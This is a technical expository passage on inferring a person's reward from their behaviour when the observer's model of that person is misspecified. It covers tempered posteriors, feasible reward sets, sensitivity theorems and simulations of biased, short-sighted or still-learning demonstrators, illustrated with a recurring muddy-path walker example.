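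One could object that real behaviour is richer than this, since someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who likes reading. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point to a precedent in language modelling. Researchers expected models built on grammatical trees to predict words better than models that treated text as a simple sequence, but the simpler models did better. The precedent doesn't prove much about preferences, but it does show that a more faithful model of a process can have a worse predictive score. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For the walker, these would be choices at new detour lengths, where the wrong β shows up.

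They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings an unknown reward. One Bayesian model treated her as optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate effort too much weight. After six days of waiting, the first model assigned a very high probability that the reward was too small to justify the work. When she finished on day nine, its estimate jumped back to near the prior mean, because under that model only heavy noise could explain the whole sequence. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring. This is a single simulated person, but the timing of the error matters, since software acting on the first model's posterior on day six might well have dropped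 the task from her calendar.

More varied observations would not fix every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a very wide range of situations, but they argue that it may still be false.

### Giving the data less weight

Statisticians have a standard remedy for posteriors that narrow too fast, which is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1:

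P_η(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^η × P(R)

With η = 0.5, two observations count as one. The result is called a power or tempered posterior. Generalised Bayes, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker set out in 2016, also replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss function that links data to parameters, still multiplied by η.

This works when only the width is wrong. For the walker who decides once a week, η = 0.2 restores 95% coverage, whether the observer has a hundred mornings or a hundred thousand. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, give another example, where the data have variance 1 but the model assumes variance σ². Setting η = σ² gives exactly the posterior that the correct variance would have given. In a normal model, the assumed variance doesn't affect the data's estimate of the mean. In the Boltzmann model, the noise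 parameter β multiplies the reward, as β(w − d), so a mistake about β leads to a mistake about the reward.

Tempering cannot undo that. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves that tempered posteriors, too, become approximately normal under a wrong model, on the assumption that they concentrate on the closest parameter value. For the walker that value is 3 whatever η is. Lowering η to 0.5 widens the interval around 3 by a factor of √2, whereas lowering β to 0.5 would have moved the centre to 4. The interval can reach the true value only by growing wide enough to take in the whole error:

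| Mornings | Standard deviation of w | Distance from 3 to 4, in standard deviations | Largest η whose 95% interval reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 14 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 44 | 0.0020 |

The product of η and the number of mornings is always about 20, so to keep w = 4 inside the interval, the observer has to treat any number of mornings as though there had been 20. No fixed η does this. An η that shrinks with the data has to do so at a rate that depends on the size of the bias, which the observer does not know. Even then, the interval runs from 2 to 4, and half of it lies on the wrong side of 3.

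Lee and colleagues explain that an observer cannot simply put a prior on η and learn it from the same data as the other parameters. They learn it from held-out data instead, using one criterion for estimation and another for prediction. Under the estimation criterion, a good η gives high posterior density to the pseudo-true parameter, their term for the value closest to the truth in KL divergence. This is a sensible target in many problems, and their method beat ordinary Bayesian inference on simulated test data. In the walker's case, though, the pseudo-true value is 3, and the estimate from the 73 detours is almost exactly that. With plenty of held-out mornings, the criterion would therefore favour an η well above 1, which would make the interval even narrower.

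Predictive accuracy is no better a guide for choosing η. SafeBayes, a method by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, chooses the η with which earlier observations best predict later ones. The observer with the wrong β already predicts the choices at d = 2 correctly, so its predictions give no reason to lower η. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by McLatchie and others that predictions hardly depend on η when the sample is large and η stays within fixed bounds.

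A different loss function doesn't help either, because w = 3 reproduces the walker's choice probabilities exactly, so every divergence between the model's distribution and the walker's is zero there. This includes the broad family of divergences from which Lee and colleagues derive their losses, some of which make inference less sensitive to outliers. Resampling the data and averaging the results also fails, since the walker takes the detour on about 73% of the resampled mornings too.

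Tempering is more useful when the observer has another source of information. Suppose the walker also says that the mud is as bad as 4 extra steps, and the observer gives this answer a standard deviation of 0.5. Combining it with the hundred choices at full weight gives 3.17 ± 0.40, which still misses 4. Tempering only the choices, with η = 0.1, gives 3.67 ± 0.80, which contains 4. With 1,000 choices, the same η gives 3.17 ± 0.40 again. Lee and colleagues report that Shen and others showed in 2023, for a class of regression models, that an η learned from two data sets with different true parameters tends to zero as the data sets grow. For the walker, that would mean the observer gradually ignores the demonstrations and relies on the answer.

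### Keeping every reward within ε of explaining the behaviour

The feasible set of Kim and colleagues, which holds every reward consistent with the demonstrator's declared ε, needs no likelihood and assigns no probabilities to its members. In the muddy-path example, a walker who takes the detour on 73% of mornings loses 0.27 × (w − 2) per morning on average if w is above 2, and 0.73 × (2 − w) if it is below. Requiring the loss to be at most ε gives a range for w:

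| Declared ε | Values of w in the set |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.86 to 2.37 |
| 0.54 | 1.26 to 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.63 to 5.7 |

Observing more mornings makes the estimate of 73% more precise but does not shrink the range of w, so more data alone cannot collapse the range onto a false value. The range contains the true w = 4 whenever ε is at least 0.54, the amount this walker actually loses each morning. An observer who is unsure of ε can therefore choose a high value, which only widens the range. An observer who is unsure of β has no similarly safe choice, because a value that is too high or too low moves the estimate away from the truth.

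If the declared ε is too small, however, the original failure returns. At ε = 0.1 the set is a narrow range near 2, and at ε = 0 it contains only w = 2, since a walker who sometimes takes each route can be exactly optimal only if the routes are equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the declared limits rule out none of the rewards they aim to recover. Under this assumption, they prove that if some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average ε, the truly best policy is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. They also prove that this can hold when no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' different failings together rule out every badly wrong reward.

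They also prove that a likelihood can give the wrong answer in a case where the set of rewards consistent with each demonstrator's ε does not. In their example, one of two actions is better. A good demonstrator nearly always takes it, and many bad demonstrators always take the worse one. The observer declares ε = 1 for the bad demonstrators, which excludes no rewards, so only the good demonstrator's small ε narrows the set. A Boltzmann model with a fixed positive β for each demonstrator cannot represent someone who reliably picks the worse action. It can explain the bad demonstrators' choices only by giving the worse action a higher reward, and with enough of them the margin can be almost as large as the reward scale allows.

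Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly best policy fell short under that reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the Boltzmann-type baseline, but from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method. In a test with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one arithmetic tool, their method ranked the right answer above a nearly right one about 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the baseline.

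These comparisons favour the feasible set somewhat. In the grid, the baseline had to use β = 1 for every demonstrator instead of estimating it. The experiments also tested only the reward that the method picks from the set, which is the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy, so they don't show how often the set contains the true reward. Without probabilities, the set gives a best and a worst case but no expected loss. An observer who spreads probability evenly over the set has chosen a prior that the demonstrations cannot correct.

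The hardest practical question is how to choose ε. Kim and colleagues list the need for it as a limitation and suggest starting with a generous value and tightening it while watching validation performance. For the walker, each tightening lowers the top of the range of w, and the range excludes the true w as soon as ε falls below 0.54. The choices at d = 2 don't show when that happens.

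## How large the reward error can be: theorems on misspecified demonstrators

Assuming β = 1 for a walker whose true β was 0.5 moved the estimate of w from 4 to 3. That error in β is large, and a careful observer might make a smaller one. But no model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the demonstrator model can cause a large error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find that under fairly mild assumptions the two errors stay in proportion. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The two sets of theorems use different measures of error and allow different candidate rewards.

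### Two measures of a model's error

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, which for the walker is w. The observer assumes that someone with parameters θ follows the policy π̃, but the demonstrator follows π*. The observer uses no prior and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̃. The reward error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true θ*.

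They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in two versions. The worst-case policy divergence is the largest value over every state and every possible θ:

sup_θ sup_s KL(π*(· | s; θ) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ))

The weighted policy divergence looks only at the true θ* and averages over states according to how often the demonstrator visits them:

E_s [KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

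A small worst-case divergence means the model is nearly right about every possible person in every situation, while a small weighted divergence means only that it is nearly right about this person in the situations they encounter. For the walker with β = 0.5 and w = 4, the weighted divergence at d = 2 is 0.083 per morning, as in the last section. The worst-case divergence over all w from 0 to 10 is about 0.13.

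### A demonstrator almost identical to the model

The bad news in Hong and colleagues' paper is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions. Take any data set, any assumed model and any tolerance ε, however small. There is always a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is below ε, but whose true reward parameters lie at least half the largest possible distance from the estimate. The theorem also requires each recorded action to be this demonstrator's most probable action, so the data are not a fluke of the usual kind. (Hong and colleagues print the result for squared distances, as more than half of the largest squared distance. That cannot hold in general, because if θ lies between 0 and 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error is at most 0.25. Their construction does support the version with plain distances.)

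The construction picks a θ* as far from the estimate as possible. For every other θ, the demonstrator follows the model exactly. For θ*, the demonstrator also follows the model, except within a distance δ of each recorded action, where the construction raises the probability density to the highest value it ever takes under the model. This makes θ* the best fit to the recorded actions. The change hardly affects the divergence when δ is small, and for n recorded actions a δ of order ε/n is small enough.

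Their illustration has a single state and an action a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). People with θ near 1 prefer high actions, and those with θ near 0 prefer low ones. The observer sees one action near the top of the range and infers that θ is about 1. But if the density for people with θ below 0.001 is actually a billion times higher than in the model in a tiny window around that action, the true θ is near 0, and the estimate is wrong by almost the whole range of θ. If the action was 0.99 and the window is 10⁻¹³ wide, the divergence between the model and such a person's behavior is only about 0.001.

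Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. The illustration supports this doubt, since the person in it would choose an action inside the window about once in 17,000 tries, even though the density peaks there. The error would also disappear with more data. A hundred fresh choices by the same person would look like those of anyone else with θ near 0, and would typically favour that value over θ = 1 by millions to one. With the wrong β, by contrast, each further morning adds support for the same false w.

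### When the errors stay in proportion

The good news needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the log-probability of the action, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c > 0. Under this assumption, Hong and colleagues state that

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × (weighted policy divergence).

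This is because the average log-probability that the model gives to the demonstrator's actions, as a function of θ, peaks at θ̃ and falls away at least as fast as the parabola. At θ* it is therefore at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² below the peak. The drop cannot exceed the weighted divergence, which measures how far the model at θ* falls short of describing the behaviour perfectly, because even at the peak the model can at best describe the behaviour perfectly. Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both policies, but this argument needs it only for the observer's.

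For a Boltzmann walker the curvature is β²p(1 − p), the same quantity as the information per choice. If w can lie between 0 and 4, the smallest curvature at d = 2 and β = 1 is 0.105, and the bound on the squared error is 2 × 0.083/0.105, or about 1.6. The actual squared error is 1, so the bound is quite tight. If w can be as high as 10, the smallest curvature falls to 0.0003, because a walker who hates mud that much almost never takes the shortcut. The bound is then about 490, although the squared distance between any two values in the range is at most 100. If w has no upper limit, no positive c exists.

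Hong and colleagues illustrate the log-concavity assumption with ice cream. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. They also give a case that violates the assumption. A person in the centre of a nine-square grid must choose a direction, and going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, the probability of going up falls and then rises again, so its logarithm cannot be concave.

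Strong log-concavity also rules out every unidentifiable direction. The log-probability of each choice is flat in G, the reward for getting home, so its curvature there is zero. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ* fits the data best, and they regard identifiability as a separate question. They define θ* as the value that best explains the recorded data under the demonstrator's real policy, which removes sampling noise. The bound is therefore zero for a perfect model, even though the estimate of w after a hundred mornings has a standard deviation of 0.23.

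They then bound the divergence itself for two common biases. If the demonstrator misjudges the transition probabilities, the bound grows in proportion to the largest misjudgement. If the demonstrator is short-sighted, it grows with the gap between the assumed discount factor γ̃ and the real one γ*:

weighted divergence ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this gives about 167, which is too large to rule out anything. So in long tasks the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

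### Gridworlds, Lunar Lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested in two kinds of environment whether natural biases satisfy the assumption. The first was an 8-by-4 grid with walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer "waypoint" worth 1. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the demonstrator had accurate beliefs. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, so they headed for the distant goal past the lava. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In three layouts, the reward error grew less than linearly with the weighted divergence, and small divergences produced small errors.

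The second environment was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Demonstrators who misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and demonstrators who were only partly trained, produced the same pattern as in the grids.

In a test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 players and trained a policy to imitate their pooled behaviour. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model mixed near-optimal play with the imitated human policy. As the human share grew, both the divergence and the error in the pad's estimated position shrank, and no small modelling error caused a disastrous estimate.

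This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, which could be inferred from the behaviour. The human test also improved the model by mixing in the policy that generated the data, which moved the model straight towards the truth. Replacing a crude theory of human play with a better one is not guaranteed to do that.

### What the bound implies for a posterior

The centre of the posterior converges to the same point as the maximum-likelihood estimate, provided the prior does not exclude that point, so the bound also limits how far the centre can end up from the truth. The bound does not limit overconfidence. At a detour rate of 73%, an error of only 0.1 in w reaches the edge of the 95% interval after about 2,000 mornings. Better models of the demonstrator postpone this overconfidence.

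An observer would need other evidence about how people choose to widen the interval by the bound, because the weighted divergence depends on the true reward. The observer can measure only how well the model fits at its own estimate, and for the walker the fit at w = 3 is perfect. If the bound were known, widening by it would add √1.6, or about 1.3, on each side of the walker's estimate, with w between 0 and 4. That is more than enough to include the true w.

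### Which mistakes preserve the ranking of policies

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask whether the inferred reward would still lead to the right decisions, rather than how far the inferred parameters are from the true ones. They treat a demonstrator model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes the function f, while the demonstrator follows g. With unlimited data, the observer infers some reward R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward.

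The model f tolerates g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and that f can reproduce any behaviour g produces. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Two rewards meet the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger if they rank all policies in the same order. The rankings match exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, redistribution over successor states and positive scaling.

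Most of the results follow from the lemma that f tolerates g exactly when, for each reward R, g(R) = f(R′) for some reward R′ equivalent to R. The table gives the consequences for the three standard models.

| Observer's model | Tolerated if the best policies must match | Tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No mistake | No mistake, and the model fails even when it is correct |
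| Boltzmann | Any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | Any demonstrator who acts as a maximum-entropy one would under a reward with the same best policies | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Under the optimal model, all rewards with the same best policies produce the same behaviour, so the model tolerates no demonstrator who acts differently. The Boltzmann model tolerates the most misspecification, but it does not tolerate a maximum-entropy demonstrator, who can prefer a worse action because it leads to a place with more options. Boltzmann and maximum-entropy walkers behave identically on the muddy path only because the choice there does not affect anything later.

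### Why a wrong β can be harmless, and when it is not

Doubling the reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so a person with β = 0.5 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and half the reward. An observer who assumes β = 1 therefore infers half the true reward, and halving the reward does not change the ranking of policies.

The muddy-path example, where the wrong β led to the wrong route, differs because the observer there knew the step penalty. Suppose the walker with β = 0.5 and w = 4 faces a two-step detour on half the mornings and a 3.5-step detour on the others. An observer who assumes β = 1 and knows neither penalty finds that a mud penalty of 2 and a step penalty of 0.5 fit both detour rates exactly. Both are half their true values, so this observer correctly recommends the detour whenever it takes fewer than four steps. An observer who knows that the step penalty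 is 1 has to rule out that harmless error. Its estimate of w settles at about 3.44, so it wrongly recommends the mud on the 3.5-step mornings. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, the wrong β is not a tolerated error here, because no candidate reward reproduces the walker's behaviour.

Even the harmless version miscalibrates some statements. With the halved reward, the loss from taking the mud on a 3.5-step morning appears to be 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, when it is 0.5. A robot can choose between routes without knowing the right scale, but it needs the scale to weigh this loss against a fixed penalty, such as the trouble of asking.

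### Wrong discounting, wrong dynamics and small perturbations

If the assumed discount factor γ is wrong, potential shaping at that γ can change how the reward ranks policies at the real one, as it can when a robot's discount factor differs from the demonstrator's. If the assumed transition probabilities are wrong, redistribution can also change the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that when a demonstrator model's predictions are unaffected by these two changes to the reward, as with all three standard models, a reward inferred with the wrong γ or dynamics is not guaranteed to have even the right optimal policies. In 2023 they still expected a nearly correct γ to give a reward that ranks policies similarly, but they left the question for later work.

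Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. They take the smallest member of each reward's equivalence class, scale it to length 1, and define the distance between two rewards as half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if the rankings are opposite. A model tolerates a mistake up to ε if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, the tolerated demonstrators are exactly those who act as the model would predict for a reward within ε of their own.

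Under this measure, any two different discount factors, however close, allow errors of 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it, provided that actions affect what happens next. The same holds for any two different sets of transition probabilities. These errors are substantial, since a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two scaled rewards.

Skalse and Abate also consider demonstrators whose policies may differ from the model's in any way, as long as they stay close to it. A model can keep the reward error small for all of these demonstrators only if rewards that are far apart always produce clearly different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous demonstrator model has this property, so neither the Boltzmann model nor the maximum-entropy model has it.

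The walker example shows why. At d = 2 and β = 1, a walker with w = 2.01 takes the detour on 50.25% of mornings, and one with w = 1.99 on 49.75%. They behave almost identically but rank the two routes in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1. Choosing the wrong route, however, loses only 0.01 per morning. If the perturbation comes only from having few observations, the posterior reflects the uncertainty, since after a hundred mornings it is spread widely on both sides of 2. A real bias of that size would take roughly 150,000 mornings to make the posterior confident of the wrong order. This is reassuring only if β is right. A very erratic walker with β = 0.005 and w = 4 also takes the detour on 50.25% of mornings, and this walker loses 2 every time the robot picks the mud.

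### What divides the two readings

Hong and colleagues would treat the walkers at 2.01 and 1.99 as almost identical, because they measure distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for rewards with opposite rankings and huge for rewards with the same ranking. They also object that assuming a unique best-fitting reward is unrealistic in most applications, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition. Hong and colleagues themselves list uniqueness, log-concavity and their distance measure as limitations. But the ranking measure ignores the size of the loss. The parameter distance reflects that size better on the muddy path, though it can be nearly uninformative in a task with many unidentifiable directions.

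The set of candidate rewards probably matters more than the choice of distance. Suppose the walker incurs the penalties for the two extra steps one after the other and discounts the second at 0.95, so the detour's total penalty is 1.95. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates 1.9. With β = 1 known and log-odds of 1, the observer infers w = 2.9 instead of 2.95. The error is small because only the reward for mud is unknown. If the observer allowed any reward on any transition, the candidates would include the large potential-shaping terms behind the 2024 theorem, and the walker's choices would not rule them out.

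The theorems also differ in which true rewards they cover. The optimistic bound concerns the expected error for one true reward, and its weighted divergence is specific to that demonstrator. The pessimistic results require a guarantee for every true reward at once, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to violate it. Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted set of rewards or a more probabilistic definition might soften their results. A Bayesian observer already takes a probabilistic approach by adopting a prior, and so depends on that prior being right. An observer with a few well-chosen reward features is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe, while one who fits a flexible neural network is closer to Skalse and Abate's.

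### The price of a wrong temperature

Villin and colleagues give a result for maximum-entropy demonstrators that lies between these readings. In an appendix on misspecified experts, they suppose that the expert's real rationality coefficient is η_E while the learner assumes η. The expert then behaves exactly like a correctly modelled expert whose reward weights are all multiplied by η_E/η, provided that the learner's limit on the size of the weights allows the rescaled reward. Their guarantees apply to the rescaled reward, and using it in place of the true one adds a cost of at most

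(η_E/η − 1)² × K,

where K measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to the size of the reward. Further demonstrations do not remove this cost.

They count value in the maximum-entropy way, as reward plus a bonus for randomness. A wrong coefficient therefore loses value even though it leaves the ranking of policies by reward alone unchanged, because the learner strikes the wrong balance between reward and randomness. For the walker with w = 4 at d = 2, a true β of 0.5 and an assumed β of 1 give a loss of 0.083 per morning, equal to the divergence. With a true β of 0.75, the loss falls to 0.017, about a fifth as much, while the error in w falls only by half, from 1 to 0.5. So for a modest mistake about β, the loss in value shrinks much faster than the error in the reward.

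The proof covers only mismatches below a limit that depends on η and on the square of the number of steps, and in long tasks this limit is extremely small. With the settings of Villin and colleagues' experiments (100 steps, η = 20 and features of length at most 1), and with reward weights of length 1, the guarantee holds only if the assumed coefficient is within about five parts in a million of the true one. The quadratic pattern may well extend much further, as it roughly does for the walker, but the theorem does not establish that.

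## Which mistakes about the demonstrator do the most damage

The theorems on reward error cover every possible demonstrator or every possible reward, including contrived ones. Simulations can measure how much harm a particular, realistic mistake does. Three small studies from 2020 and 2021 did this with exact Bayesian inference in toy environments. They used simulated demonstrators because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward, as *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out.

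### Biases that inform and biases that mislead

A perfect planner works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, by a rule known as the Bellman update:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Chan and colleagues model biases by changing one part of this rule at a time.

| Part of the rule | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Average over actions, weighted towards better ones | Boltzmann noise |
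| Transition probabilities | Sharper or flatter than the real ones | Misjudging one's control over chance |
| Transition probabilities | Tilted towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Logarithm of gains and losses, with losses scaled separately | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | Largest single reward counts, not the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Lower γ, a limit of h steps, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

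Their main test used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. They scored the posteriors by log loss, the average negative log of the probability given to the true reward. A uniform posterior scores 4.16, and certainty about the true reward scores 0.

When the observer knew the bias exactly, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more about the reward from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from optimal behaviour. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the observer learned less. Optimal behaviour is often the same under many rewards, while a biased person's behaviour may vary more with the reward. For example, the walker who always takes the detour reveals only that w is at least 2.

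The effect appears in a driving simulation where a driver wants to merge between two slower cars and an observer infers which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, and the observer's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as guessing (1.386). The loss fell to 0.824 with a five-step horizon and 0.690 with three steps, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed overtook by leaving the road. The improvement at five steps, 0.562, is what the observer would gain by telling one weight apart from the other three, and the improvement at three steps is about what it would gain by separating the weights into two pairs. So the observer probably learned only which group the driver's weight belonged to.

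The same short-sightedness misleads an observer who doesn't know about it. Chan and colleagues use a five-by-five grid of ice with a hole and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4. Suppose the far square is worth 4 and the near one either 1 or 0. An optimal demonstrator takes the long way round the hole to the far square in both cases, so the observer can't tell the cases apart. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead heads for the near square if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows the horizon can tell them apart.

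Suppose the observer models this person as a Boltzmann demonstrator. Such a demonstrator would walk to the near square only if it were worth not much less than the far one, so the observer concludes that the two have similar values and gives almost no probability to the true values of 4 and 1. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the far square, so their walk carries no information about it. Seeing the same walk again makes the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

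Across the random environments, treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational increased log loss by far more than any difference in loss between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the posterior did worse than the prior, which can happen because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A posterior that gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, compared with 4.16 for a uniform distribution. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Boltzmann model, since the observer fixed β at 10 and could not lower it when the model fitted the behaviour badly.

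However, an observer's model with the right type of bias at the wrong strength often still beat the Boltzmann model. So did a model that assumed a low discount factor when the demonstrator had a fixed horizon, or the reverse. Both biases are forms of short-sightedness, so they push behaviour in the same direction.

Recent human data support part of this. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and used existing data on 47 people in a highway-driving task. Their method fits several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, then learns which planner best matches people in each situation. They compared it with a standard method that assumes full-length planning. On unseen episodes, their method predicted the exact action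 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, against 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% against 62.9% in the highway task. Yet the two methods inferred consistent rewards, so ignoring short-sightedness may have done little harm to the inferred reward in these tasks. The agreement doesn't prove this, because both methods could be wrong in the same way and the participants' true rewards are unknown.

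### Options the person never had

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies the mistake illustrated by the fenced-off shortcut, in which the observer is wrong about which options the person has. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

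If the person does something that isn't on the observer's list, the observer can tell that the list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues sort the other cases into five classes. They simulated people showing a robot the best path on their own list, in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The robot knew the reward for reaching the goal but not the weights on lava and on each step taken. Each class had 24 trials. Regret is the loss compared with a robot that had the right list, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

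| Class | Observer's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some, adds others | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | Leaves out some, adds others | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

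Most of these mistakes are mild, and the median regret was 0 in every class. Swapping the person's list with the observer's turns A1 into A2, and vice versa, and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its swapped version. The second condition is doubtful for real people, because if they mostly overlook options, the observer's list will usually be longer.

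The largest regret in class B3 was 24.7, which by itself accounts for half of the class's mean. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the person has only two paths, both poor, and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that path alongside others that are all shorter and cross less lava. The person's choice is the worst on this list, so the robot concludes that they like long walks and lava, when in fact they dislike both.

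The same thing can happen on the muddy path. Suppose the pavement is closed, and a walker with w = 4 and β = 1 must choose between the mud and a flooded underpass with a known penalty of 10. The walker takes the mud almost every time. Suppose an observer believes the choice was between the mud and a two-step detour, and sees the walker take the mud on all 100 of 100 mornings. Starting from a uniform prior on w from 0 to 10, the observer puts more than 95% of its posterior probability on w below 0.25. Once the pavement reopens, a robot acting on this posterior will send the walker through the mud even if the detour now takes only one step.

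Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since B3 cannot occur when the list includes everything the person could do. I expect this to help less than their averages imply. In the walker example, adding the underpass to the observer's list turns the B3 error into a B2 error but hardly changes the posterior, because the underpass is such a poor alternative that rejecting it gives almost no evidence about w. The harm comes from wrongly including the pavement.

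Another of their experiments shows that a robot can do worse by considering more paths than the person did. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending, while the robot also considered paths that stay away from it. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person never considered it. The robot's posterior was wider than it would have been with the right list of paths, which made the robot less confident than it should have been, but its regret was still 0.67.

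More recent work models why people miss options or hazards. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulate drivers who tend to overlook ice on the road in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Drivers with a strong tendency to do this cross the ice and risk sliding into parked cars. An observer who assumes they are paying full attention might think they are indifferent to collisions.

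### Demonstrators who are still learning

The assumption that a demonstrator's policy stays the same fails when the demonstrator is new to the task and still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulate demonstrators who start by valuing every action at 0, choose actions by applying the Boltzmann rule to their current estimates, and update those estimates after each attempt. An observer who models this learning simulates a learner for each candidate reward, gives it the real demonstrator's experience so far, and checks how well it predicts the next attempt.

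The choices of a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal rewards that a settled demonstrator's choices don't. Suppose the walker is new to the neighbourhood and arriving home is worth G = 10, with w = 4, d = 2 and β = 1. On the first evening the walker picks a route at random, and afterwards values each route at the reward it brought. If the first choice is the mud, the walker now values the mud at 10 − 4 = 6 and the untried pavement at 0, so the odds of taking the mud again are about 400 to 1. The walker will probably take the mud for 100 evenings in a row, and an observer who assumes a settled walker will conclude that w is tiny. An observer who knows that the walker is still learning will conclude instead that G − w is large, which a settled walker's choices could never show. Once the walker has tried both routes, their values are 6 and 8, G cancels out again, and later choices give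 no more evidence about it.

Giles and Chan found the same effect in an environment with four candidate rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so settled behaviour cannot distinguish them. For a learner with β = 5, the posterior probability of the true reward approached 1 over 500 attempts.

They measured how much ignoring learning harms inference in an icy grid like the one above, with 25 candidate rewards that each had a prior probability of 4%. When the demonstrator was learning and the observer assumed a settled Boltzmann policy, the average posterior probability of the true reward after 181 attempts was barely above 4%. The opposite mistake, treating a settled demonstrator as a learner, did about as badly. After so many attempts, the posterior was probably confident in most runs, usually about the wrong reward, rather than still spread across the candidates.

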